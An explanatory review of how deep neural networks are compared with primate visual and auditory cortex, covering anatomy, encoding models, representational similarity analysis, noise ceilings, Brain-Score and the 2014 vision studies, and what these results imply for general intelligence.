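# Neural network models of visual and auditory cortex, and what they show about general intelligence

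## Sensory cortex, deep networks and the question between them

Sensory cortex is the part of the cerebral cortex that processes input from the senses, here vision and hearing. A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its answers improve. During the 2010s, neuroscientists found that networks trained only on such tasks could also predict much of the brain activity that pictures and sounds cause in monkeys and people. Kell and McDermott, in *Deep neural network models of sensory systems*, describe these networks as the first to give good predictions for the higher sensory areas, where earlier models had done poorly.

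Some people conclude from this that engineers have found roughly how the cortex works, and that continuing with the same approach will give machines general intelligence. Others conclude that the networks have mastered perception, a modest part of what minds do, and will get no further. Both conclusions depend on anatomy, how a network learns, and what the recording instruments detect.

### The ventral stream

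About half of a monkey's neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex, processes visual information. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, trace the route that supports recognizing objects. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then to V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). These four cortical areas form the ventral stream. Each begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and much of IT is active about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. A separate dorsal stream helps guide the eyes and shape the hand around an object.

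Neurons respond to different features at different stages of the visual pathway. A V1 neuron responds to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the view. Some V4 neurons are tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026), and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes over a larger area. Few IT neurons detect only one thing. DiCarlo and colleagues show a typical IT neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures, and those pictures had no obvious feature in common. The pattern of activity across many such neurons encodes an object's identity, and neuroscientists call this kind of pattern a representation.

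The brain needs several stages for this because an object almost never casts the same image twice, as its distance, angle, lighting and background change. Two views of one face can differ greatly pixel by pixel, while pictures of two different people can be nearly alike. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. They treat the responses of *n* neurons to one image as a point in *n*-dimensional space, where all the views of a car form one curved surface and all the views of a dog form another. In the retina the two surfaces are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By IT they are flat and separate enough for a single plane to divide them. A simple rule can then distinguish the car from the dog. It multiplies each neuron's response by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and gives the answer "car" if the total passes a threshold. A few hundred IT neurons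 are enough for this rule to work well across moderate changes of position, size and background.

Everything that IT neurons convey about a scene was already present in the retina, but in a form that a simple rule could not read. Yamins concludes in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems* that the ventral stream is a poor channel for information, since each stage can only lose detail, and that its job is to make the useful facts easy to read. Category, position, size and pose are all easier to read from IT than from earlier areas.

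Most of this evidence concerns core object recognition, which means identifying an object from a brief glance. Monkeys can respond to a picture in about 250 milliseconds and people in about 350, including the time to move a hand or an eye. This speed suggests that signals pass just once from V1 to IT, and DiCarlo and colleagues adopt that as their working hypothesis. The cortex also has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones, and researchers disagree about how much they contribute.

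### Auditory cortex

Auditory cortex has a similar layout, though anatomists know it less well. In *Feedforward and feedback projections of caudal belt and parabelt areas*, Hackett, de la Mothe and colleagues (2014) count thirteen auditory areas in monkeys, grouped into three regions. Three areas form a core, about eight form a belt around it, and two form the parabelt beyond. The core connects densely with the belt, and the belt connects strongly with the parabelt, but few fibres run straight from core to parabelt, so sound information seems to move outwards in steps. It also seems to move from the back of auditory cortex towards the front. In both directions, neurons further along tend to respond later, to a wider band of frequencies, and to more specific kinds of sound. Hackett and colleagues judged that research on this wiring was more than twenty years behind research on visual cortex.

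The human core lies in Heschl's gyrus, a fold on the upper side of the temporal lobe, but *Effects of Aging and Adult-Onset Hearing Loss on Cortical Auditory Regions* (2016) notes that its subdivisions are still debated. Researchers usually distinguish primary auditory cortex, which corresponds to the core, from the nonprimary areas around it.

Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, synthesised a partner for each of 36 natural sounds. Each partner had the same overall mix of frequencies and the same amounts of fluctuation over time and across frequency, but lacked the original's larger structure, so speech no longer contained phonemes and music had no melody. Brain scans showed almost the same response to both versions in primary auditory cortex, but sharply different responses in nonprimary areas, including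 those that favour speech or music. This suggests that primary cortex registers fairly simple acoustic properties, while the areas around it pick up the structure that makes a sound a word or a tune.

The steps may not form a single chain, however. Hullett, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*, recorded from the brain surface of 17 people listening to spoken sentences. Some frontal sites responded as early as the earliest sites in the superior temporal gyrus, the strip of cortex that contains much of the nonprimary auditory region, and they carried the same acoustic information. On the standard account, the frontal lobe should respond only after the temporal lobe has processed the speech. Hullett and colleagues infer that the frontal lobe receives direct input from the thalamus or primary cortex. *Causal evidence from invasive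 recordings reveals distributed acoustic feature encoding* (2026) likewise treats the choice between serial and parallel accounts of voice recognition as open. A sequence of stages is a good first description of the ventral stream but describes auditory cortex less accurately.

### Deep networks

A network consists of units, which are loosely modelled on neurons. A unit takes in a set of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

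*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

A common choice of *f* sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, each layer would compute only weighted sums, and any number of layers would be equivalent to one.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the pixels of an image or the frequencies of a sound, and each later layer receives the output of the layer before it. A network with many layers is called "deep". The last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each of the thousand object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The word "representation" is used as it is for the brain, to mean the pattern of activity with which a layer responds to an image or sound.

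At the start the weights are random and the answers worthless. Training needs an objective, usually a quantity *L*, the loss, that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. For every weight the computer works out how *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers *L*:

*w* ← *w* − *λ* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *λ* sets the step size, and the method is called gradient descent. Backpropagation is the usual way to find all the slopes ∂*L*/∂*w* at once, working backwards from the last layer. After many small steps on perhaps a million labelled pictures, the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to more complex shapes, although no programmer wrote those features in.

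Researchers train a task-optimised network on a task alone and compare it with the brain only afterwards. Yamins reduces the method to three choices: a class of architectures, an objective and a learning rule. These choices also make the network a hypothesis about the brain. If evolution and experience shaped the ventral stream to recognise objects, then a network optimised for the same task, within similar structural limits, may arrive at a similar solution.

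Most of the networks in the early comparisons were convolutional. In a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position, so a filter for vertical edges can detect them anywhere. Pooling then merges the responses of neighbouring units. As a result, units in later layers respond to increasingly large parts of the image, much as neurons do along the ventral stream. Some of this similarity is deliberate, since pooling was partly inspired by mid-century discoveries about cells in V1. But the networks copy the brain only loosely. The brain has no known place to store a single filter for use across the whole visual field, and Yamins defends the shared weights only as a reasonable approximation.

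A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, mixes information in another way. It cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or square patches of an image, and computes a new value for each piece from all the others:

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

In this formula *v*ⱼ is the content of piece *j*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention from piece *i* to piece *j*. In a convolution the weights depend only on the relative position of two points and stay fixed after training. Attention values depend on the content of the pieces, so the network recomputes them for every input. A piece can also draw on a distant one as early as the first layer. Engineers developed this design to translate text and did not model it on visual cortex, but its weights still come from gradient descent.

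### Recording the brain

Any claim that a network matches the brain is a claim about measurements from some instrument. The most precise measurements come from microelectrodes, thin wires in the tissue that pick up the electrical spikes of single neurons. In studies of IT, the experimenter typically shows a monkey a picture and counts a neuron's spikes over the next several tens or hundreds of milliseconds. But the wires reach only a tiny share of the neurons in an area.

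Recordings from electrodes in or on human brains are rarer. *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron* (2013) points out that essentially all such recordings come from patients with severe epilepsy, and that doctors place the electrodes where treatment requires. It is uncertain whether the results hold for other people. Electrodes on the brain's surface, like those Hullett and colleagues used, sum the activity of many neurons but preserve its timing.

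Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, works from outside the skull and covers the whole brain. It tracks neural activity indirectly, by measuring the oxygen level of the blood, which changes when nearby neurons become active. Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, put its precision at a few millimetres in space and about a second in time. The blood response peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire, according to *Brain-computer interface* (2026). fMRI is therefore too slow to resolve the 100 milliseconds between the retina and IT. It gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue that holds a very large number of neurons.

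Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) have the opposite strengths. EEG electrodes on the scalp record the summed voltage of tens of thousands of neurons acting together. The timing is precise, but the skull and other tissues blur the signal and make its source hard to find. MEG records the same currents' magnetic fields, which blur less. Williams and Henson put MEG's spatial precision at a few centimetres.

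### From perception to general intelligence

General cognition consists of abilities that people use across many subjects, such as reasoning, planning, holding and manipulating information in working memory, forming abstractions, and learning new things with little practice. People use them to plan a journey, follow a proof or settle a quarrel. Here, a machine has general intelligence if it has these abilities at about the human level across a similarly wide range of tasks.

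The argument from sensory cortex to general intelligence has four steps:

1. Deep networks match sensory cortex: their internal activity predicts much of what neurons and voxels do in response to pictures and sounds.
2. The match means that the networks compute as the cortex does.
3. The rest of thought works as sensory cortex works.
4. So the same methods, taken further, lead to general intelligence.

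Each step needs a different kind of support. Experiments can establish the match, within the limits of the instruments. Inferring a shared way of computing from the match requires ruling out other reasons why two unlike systems might produce similar activity, such as the structure of the pictures themselves. The third step concerns only the brain, and it could fail even if networks were perfect models of vision. Some of its defenders appeal to cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all of neocortex runs roughly one learning algorithm on different inputs. The last step moves from biology to engineering, where it matters how much data and computing the methods would need, and what objective could train a machine to plan or reason the way classifying labelled photographs trains it to see.

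Researchers often accept part of this argument without the rest. Yamins comes close to the third step when he proposes that the logic of task optimisation may apply throughout the brain, citing early successes with hearing and movement control. But his proposal is about how to do neuroscience and makes no forecast for AI. He also writes that cognition is "not just about the passive parsing of sensory streams", and expects that models of memory, decision making and higher cognition will need substantially better algorithms.

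The opposite argument starts from the same successes. Deep networks have captured perception, the fast sorting of images and sounds into categories, but thinking is a different sort of activity, as in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's division between the mind's input systems and its central ones. On this view, deep networks will not get beyond perception. Kell and McDermott give the view some support when they suggest that the most fundamental difference between networks and human perception may be that networks are rigid. People can answer entirely new questions about a new scene, while a trained network typically does only the tasks it was trained on. But Kell and McDermott had in mind the networks of the late 2010s, most of them built to classify, and language models have since taken on a far wider range of tasks.

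This argument's conclusion also does not follow from its premises alone. Even if perception and thought differ deeply in the brain, the same training methods might still produce both in a machine. And even if the four-step argument fails, deep networks could reach general intelligence in a way that does not depend on their similarity to sensory cortex.

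## How the match between a network and a brain area is measured

The claim that deep networks match sensory cortex rests on brain alignment scores, which measure how closely a network's internal activity follows recorded brain activity. Researchers mostly compute these scores in one of two ways. An encoding model predicts the response of each neuron or voxel from the activity of the network's units. Representational similarity analysis tests whether stimuli that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same network, and each involves analysis choices that can raise or lower that network's score.

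### Fitting an encoding model

Many published scores for vision are based on recordings from two macaque monkeys, described in *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018). The monkeys viewed 2,560 grey pictures for 100 milliseconds each. Every picture had one object on an unrelated natural background and was shown about 50 times. For 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT, the experimenters averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which gives one number per site per picture. Researchers then give the network the same pictures and record the output of every unit in one of its layers. The network's weights stay fixed from this point on.

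An encoding model predicts one site's response from those outputs, nearly always as a weighted sum:

*ŷ*ᵢ = *b* + Σⱼ *β*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the output of unit *j* for picture *i*, *β*ⱼ is the weight that the researchers fit to that unit, *b* is a constant, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted response. Each neuron or voxel gets its own set of weights. Researchers have to fit these weights because no unit in the network corresponds in advance to a particular neuron, just as the neurons of two monkeys do not pair off one to one. Restricting the fit to a weighted sum prevents the regression from doing processing that the network is supposed to do. Like the simple rule that separates cars from dogs in IT, a weighted sum can only use information that is already in an easily readable form.

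A layer may have tens of thousands of units, far more than there are pictures. Ordinary regression could then reproduce every response in the fitting data, noise included, and still predict new responses badly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use this standard form, which looks for the weights that minimise

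Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² + *α* Σⱼ *β*ⱼ²

where *y*ᵢ is the measured response. The first sum is the prediction error and the second grows with the size of the weights. The number *α* sets the balance: at zero the method is ordinary regression, and at very high values all the weights shrink towards zero. To choose *α*, researchers hold back some of the fitting data, try a range of values, and keep the one that best predicts the part they held back.

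Ridge regression penalises large weights, and a unit whose output hardly varies needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so the method relies more on the units that vary most. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans of people hearing sounds, leaves the units on their original scale to preserve this effect. Other laboratories use a different regression. For example, Schrimpf and colleagues compressed each layer to 1,000 dimensions and then predicted every site from 25 combinations of those dimensions.

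The fitted weights then have to predict responses to stimuli that played no part in the fit. In the study of sounds, the researchers fitted on 83 sounds and tested on 82 others. For the monkey data, the usual practice is to fit on 90% of the pictures, test on the other 10%, and repeat this ten times with a different tenth. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses:

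*r* = cov(*y*, *ŷ*) / (sd(*y*) · sd(*ŷ*))

The correlation between predictions and measurements equals 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on absolute size, so predictions that are all half the measured values can still score 1. An area's score is the mean or median correlation across its neurons or voxels.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out that a model which captures a neuron's tuning exactly can therefore seem to perform poorly. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach on a given set of recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it, for responses averaged over repeats, as

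ceiling = √( *S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*) )

*S* is the variance of the true response across stimuli, *N* is the variance of the noise in a single presentation, and *n* is the number of presentations of each stimulus. Suppose the noise variance is 2.35 times the signal variance. The ceiling is then 0.90 with ten presentations of each stimulus and 0.55 with one. The same model that scores 0.54 on the averaged data would score only about 0.33 on single presentations.

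No one can observe *S* directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the repeats. Most commonly, they split the presentations into two halves, average each half, and compute the correlation *ρ* between the two averages across stimuli. Each average is noisier than the full average because it uses only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*), corrects for this, and the square root of the result is the ceiling for a correlation. If the halves correlate at 0.68, the formula gives 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.9.

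If a network's predictions correlate with the measured responses at 0.54, dividing by the ceiling of 0.9 gives a corrected correlation of 0.6. Squaring this gives 0.36, which means the network explains 36% of the variance that any model could explain. Both numbers correctly describe the same fit, and papers report either one. Gokce and colleagues use the corrected correlation, while *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) uses its square. Anyone who compares a 0.6 from one paper with a 0.36 from another may see a large difference between networks that fit equally well.

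Researchers sometimes confuse correlation with the share of variance explained. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a network that predicts fMRI responses to films, reports a corrected correlation of 0.54 and describes it as 54% of explainable variance. The correct share is the square of the correlation, about 29%.

Another common mistake is to leave out the square root when computing the ceiling. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) explains that split-half reliability limits the variance a model can explain, even though it looks like a correlation. Its literature survey suggests that most papers using this method treat it as a limit on the correlation. In the example, this mistake means dividing 0.54 by 0.81 instead of 0.9. The corrected score rises to 0.67, and the network seems to explain 44% of the explainable variance instead of 36%.

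A correctly computed ceiling can still be wrong. Maier and colleagues show that the usual estimates are too low if the response changes between presentations, for example because a picture has become familiar or the repeats come from different people. A ceiling that is too low makes every model look better than it is. This may be why scores for language models often exceed the ceiling under one popular method. Noise shared by several presentations instead pushes the estimate up. Where the estimate is only a lower bound, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the corrected one, which here would be 0.54 to 0.60.

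### Choosing the layer

A network usually has many more layers than the ventral stream has areas, and most layers are not labelled as matching a particular area, such as V4 or IT. Researchers commonly fit an encoding model to every layer and report the layer that predicts the area best. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, used 103 layers of a single network, though they combined the layers instead of picking one. The highest of 103 noisy scores would probably be high partly by chance, so choosing and scoring a layer on the same stimuli inflates the result. Gokce and colleagues avoid this by choosing one layer per area on the fitting data, using it for every subject, and computing the final score on held-out stimuli.

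That removes the statistical bias, but researchers still use the brain data to choose which layer stands for which area. A network could therefore score well even if its best layer for V4 came after its best layer for IT. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes a network called CORnet-S, whose designers assigned its four blocks to V1, V2, V4 and IT beforehand. This makes a poor score more likely, so a good score from the IT block is stronger evidence than the same score from the best of a hundred candidate layers.

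### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares two systems without pairing their parts. For every pair of stimuli, researchers measure how much the two patterns of activity differ, often as 1 minus the correlation between them. They do this once for the brain area and once for the network layer, which gives two tables of dissimilarities, and the score is the correlation between the tables. With three pictures there are three pairs. The numbers here are invented:

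| Pair of pictures | Brain area | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| dog and car | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| cat and car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In the brain area, the dog and the cat produce similar patterns and the car a very different one. Network A has the same arrangement, and its table correlates with the brain's at 0.95 even though its values are smaller. In network B, the dog's pattern is similar to the car's, perhaps because both pictures have grass in the background, and the correlation is −0.48. A real test needs far more than three pairs. Storrs and colleagues used 62 pictures, which make 1,891 pairs, and scanned 24 people.

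Basic RSA fits no weights, so it uses each unit's responses without reweighting them. Storrs and colleagues explain why this matters with two imaginary networks that both contain detectors for edges at every angle. One has the same number of units for each angle, while most units in the other detect a single angle. Both networks would score about equally well with an encoding model, because a weighted sum can make up for the imbalance. RSA would distinguish them because they produce different dissimilarities.

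Real networks seem to have a similar imbalance. When Storrs and colleagues reweighted the features within each layer, and then the layers themselves, the match with human IT improved by 124% on pictures and people not used in the fit. Training on ImageNet had apparently produced many of the right features in the wrong proportions. A high score from an encoding model therefore means that IT responses can be rebuilt from the layer's features, but the layer as a whole may still be organised quite differently from IT. A layer can also score well while containing any number of features that the brain lacks, because the regression will give them small weights.

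RSA does not predict the response of any single neuron, and two systems can have the same table of dissimilarities even though their individual units respond to different things. The result also depends strongly on which pictures are used. About half of the 62 pictures showed animals or people, so any model that separates living from non-living things is likely to reproduce a good part of the table.

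The choice of method can change the conclusion. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second videos. It also tested how well other people's brains predicted each person's activity. With a linear fit, the best networks predicted a person's activity at least as well as other brains did in almost every visual area. With RSA, the networks showed no similar sign of having reached that level. A claim that a network matches the brain as well as another brain does is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

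### Brain-Score

Different laboratories use different stimuli, regressions and corrections, which makes their scores hard to compare. Brain-Score is a public platform that runs many networks through the same tests. Each test, or benchmark, combines a set of recordings with a method of scoring networks against them. The 2018 version averaged three benchmarks: prediction of V4, prediction of IT, and similarity to human behaviour. For the behavioural benchmark, 1,472 people saw pictures for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects they had seen. A network scores well if it tends to make mistakes on the same choices as people do, so a network that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score.

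The platform has since grown. According to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022), a competition that ended in 2022 used 33 benchmarks, including some for V1 and V2 and some that compare the range of properties found among single neurons. MIT, where the project began, says the platform now includes dozens of datasets and also covers language.

Combining the benchmarks into one number requires deciding how much each should count. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, gave them all equal weight because any other choice seemed arbitrary. Even with equal weights, if networks differ widely on one benchmark and hardly at all on another, the first will largely determine the ranking.

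*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found that behavioural scores alone accounted for 95% of the variation in networks' overall scores, and neural scores alone for 33% (the two overlap). The two networks at the top of the overall ranking came 71st and 75th on neural scores. Averaging each network's ranks instead of its scores produced an order that correlated with the original at only 0.47. The benchmarks also agree poorly with each other, with an average correlation of about 0.2 across the 80 networks that had a full set of scores. A network's overall position is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts IT, and the separate IT score is a better one.

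Public rankings carry a further risk, which Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper. If developers keep adjusting their networks to raise a score, the networks may fit the benchmark but do worse on new animals, neurons or images. Even without such tuning, a score applies only to the kind of stimuli used to measure it. The 2,560 pictures in the monkey experiment show 64 objects from eight categories. Kubilius and colleagues balanced the test sets by object, so the regression has usually been fitted to other pictures of the same object, taken at another angle or against another background. A high score on these pictures therefore doesn't guarantee that the network can predict neural responses to a crowded street or a film.

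Kubilius and colleagues therefore assembled a harder test from 1,600 ordinary photographs and recordings from neurons in two other monkeys. The electrodes were probably near the end of their life, and only 86 of the 288 neurons responded consistently enough to use. Gokce and colleagues found that scores also depend on the amount of data. Fitting the regression on more brain recordings raised scores more than any other change they tried, so two scores are comparable only if their regressions were fitted on similar amounts of data.

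### Baselines

A corrected correlation of 0.6 means little unless we know what a much simpler model would score. One useful baseline is a bank of fixed, untrained filters that detect edges of various angles and sizes at every position in the picture. If the filters predict a voxel as well as an object-recognition network does, the network's score is no evidence that the voxel's activity is related to recognising objects. This comparison is especially important in V1, where neurons respond to edges.

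The other standard baseline is the same network before training, with its weights still random. Such a network cannot identify anything, but its convolutional structure already processes the input in useful ways, and the regression can draw on thousands of random features. Storrs and colleagues note that untrained networks predict some visual activity, and that at least one earlier study found they did so better than trained ones. In their own data, trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. If this is a relative difference, the untrained networks accounted for almost two thirds as much as the trained ones.

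Comparing a network's scores before and after training can change how the final score is interpreted. Suppose the network in the worked example, which had a corrected correlation of 0.6, had scored 0.5 before training. It would have explained 25% of the explainable variance with random weights and 36% after training. Learning to recognise objects would have added only 11 percentage points, and the other 25 would have come from the architecture, the regression and the pictures.

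## The evidence from vision

In 2014 two laboratories published the comparisons that made deep networks the leading models of the ventral stream. Both tested deep networks alongside the models that neuroscientists and engineers had used until then. One laboratory fitted encoding models to recordings from monkeys, and the other used representational similarity analysis (RSA), mostly on brain scans of people.

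### Recognition accuracy and IT prediction

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tested whether networks that recognise objects better also better predict responses in IT. They showed two macaques 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and planes, each on an unrelated natural background. The objects kept the same position, size and angle in the easiest pictures, but in the hardest they could appear anywhere in the frame, at very different sizes and turned on any axis. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

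A simple classifier that used responses from the IT sites did about as well as people at every level of difficulty. When it used responses from the V4 sites, it did about as well as people on easy pictures but much worse on hard ones. The older models also failed on the hard pictures. One of them was HMAX, whose designers had based it on the physiology of the ventral stream. Even after training on the test pictures, HMAX did worse than the classifier that used V4 responses.

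The researchers then generated almost 6,000 small convolutional networks. Each had one to three layers and 57 adjustable settings, including the number of filters and the size of the patch a unit responds to. They drew the filter weights at random, within bounds that were also among the settings. They scored every network on its accuracy at sorting the pictures into the eight categories and on the share of explainable variance it predicted at the median IT site.

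About a third of the networks had random settings. A search chose settings for another third based on accuracy, and for the rest based on how well they predicted IT. In all three groups, more accurate networks tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for accuracy. The most accurate networks in the second group predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting it. Accuracy was much more closely related to IT prediction than any single setting was. None of these networks was produced by gradient descent, so the link between accuracy and IT prediction can't be a by-product of it.

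Yamins and colleagues next used a more elaborate search to build a larger network. They ran the search on a separate set of pictures, with different objects, categories and backgrounds. The resulting network had four layers and was as accurate as the IT sites even on the hard pictures. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (a corrected correlation of about 0.70), nearly twice as much as the best older model did.

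Accurate classification alone doesn't explain how well the network predicted IT. The researchers tested a hypothetical model that contained only the category of each picture, and it predicted IT better than chance but significantly less well than the network did. The network must therefore have shared other information with IT, such as how two pictures of chairs differ. In V4, category labels explained almost none of the variance, while the network's third layer explained 51.7% and the best older model explained 34.1%.

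Even when the researchers fitted the regression on pictures from only four categories of object, it predicted which pictures from the other four would produce similar activity in IT. This partly addresses the concern that a regression succeeds only because it was fitted on other views of the same objects.

### Human and monkey IT

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared brain responses to pictures with 27 older models, a combination of all 27, and the eight layers of AlexNet. The brain data were fMRI from people viewing 96 colour pictures of isolated objects and recordings from two monkeys for 92 of the pictures. AlexNet is a convolutional network that engineers trained in 2012 on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

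The score was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Pearson's. For human IT, the estimated noise ceiling was between 0.26 and 0.48. The combination of older models scored 0.17, and AlexNet's seventh layer scored 0.24, just below the ceiling's lower bound. AlexNet also did better in monkeys, with 0.29 against 0.25, but that difference could be due to chance.

The older models failed mainly because they did not group objects as IT does. In both species, IT responds similarly to human and animal faces, although these differ widely in shape and colour, and it separates living from non-living things. Category boundaries like these accounted for 40% of the variance in human IT's table of dissimilarities, but less than 16% in every older model's.

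AlexNet's layers were also less categorical than IT. The researchers therefore used 884 other pictures to train three simple classifiers on AlexNet's features, which separated living from non-living things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They then combined the classifiers' outputs with AlexNet's layers, fitting a weight to each to match human IT. On pictures left out of the fit, the combination scored 0.38 in people, within the range of the noise ceiling, and 0.40 in monkeys. The same procedure did not improve the older models' match to IT. AlexNet apparently contained useful features that they lacked, though in the wrong proportions, as Storrs and colleagues later found for other networks. But the higher score depended on brain data and on categories the researchers had chosen, so the earlier score of 0.24 is a better measure of what training on photographs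 achieved by itself.

### The order of layers and areas

Both studies found that successive layers of a network correspond roughly to successive areas of the ventral stream. In the monkey recordings of Yamins and colleagues, the top layer of the network fitted IT best and the layer below it fitted V4 best. The correlations that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte report for AlexNet show a similar progression:

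| AlexNet layer | Human early visual cortex | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

AlexNet's match with early visual cortex peaks at layer 2 and then declines, while its match with inferior temporal cortex (IT) rises until layer 7. Layer 8, which holds the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, resembles IT much less than layer 7 does. IT is thus closer to the features AlexNet uses to classify an image than to the category scores.

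The figures for early visual cortex are weaker evidence than they look. AlexNet's best layer scored 0.17, while the bare silhouette of each object scored 0.21 and one stage of HMAX scored 0.22. Other work provides stronger evidence for the early stages. Yamins notes that the filters in a trained network's first layer come to resemble the edge detectors of V1. He also cites recordings from macaque V1 in which a trained network's early-to-middle layers predicted responses to natural pictures substantially better than hand-built models of V1 did.

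Some of this order might come from the architecture alone, since the part of the image that a unit responds to grows from layer to layer even without training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tested this by comparing networks with the same architecture but different training. After most kinds of training, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the one that best predicted V1. The same layer was best for both areas in the network with random weights and after a few kinds of training, such as detecting edges or solving jigsaws. Learning therefore contributes to the order, but only for some tasks. Even where the order appeared, it was sometimes loose, because later layers predicted the neurons almost as well as earlier ones.

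The match between the order of network layers and the order of visual areas also doesn't prove that the brain needs a hierarchy. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4. One network predicted all four areas together, and another had a separate branch for each area. They found that a network can predict these areas accurately without learning a hierarchy of representations. The anatomy and timing of the ventral stream are still good reasons to think that it works in stages, but the layer-by-layer match adds less evidence than it first seemed to.

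### Training without brain data

These results impressed researchers largely because nobody had trained the networks to imitate neurons. Earlier researchers had often fitted a separate model to each neuron in V4 and IT, and those models had limited success predicting responses to ordinary images. Yamins and colleagues used neural data only to fit the final weighted sum, so the same network could predict responses at any number of newly recorded sites.

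Training fixes AlexNet's millions of weights before the comparison with the brain begins. Yamins argues that the network therefore avoids the usual objection to models with so many adjustable numbers, which is that they can fit almost anything. Only the regression weights remain free, and researchers can equalise their number by using the same number of units from each network. Yamins also sees advantages in training a deep network on a task rather than directly on neurons. Training on neurons would take an unrealistic quantity of recordings and would not explain why the neurons respond as they do. A task suggests a reason, and on his account V4 neurons have their properties because these help later areas to recognise objects.

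As with public rankings, brain data can still influence the outcome if a laboratory tries many architectures and training tasks and reports only the combination that scores highest. *Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) criticizes most studies of networks trained without labels for trying various tasks in pursuit of a higher similarity score, with little thought about what the ventral stream does. The 2014 result is less open to this criticism because Yamins and colleagues reported the relation between accuracy and IT prediction across thousands of networks, good and bad.

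### Learning without labels

For several years, the most obvious biological objection to these models was that they were trained on labels. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into categories, and no infant or young monkey gets anything like that much instruction. In the lecture *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, Yamins (2025) called labelled training an effective stand-in for real learning but "obviously deeply wrong". Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had concluded that only training with many labels could explain IT, which made the problem more pressing.

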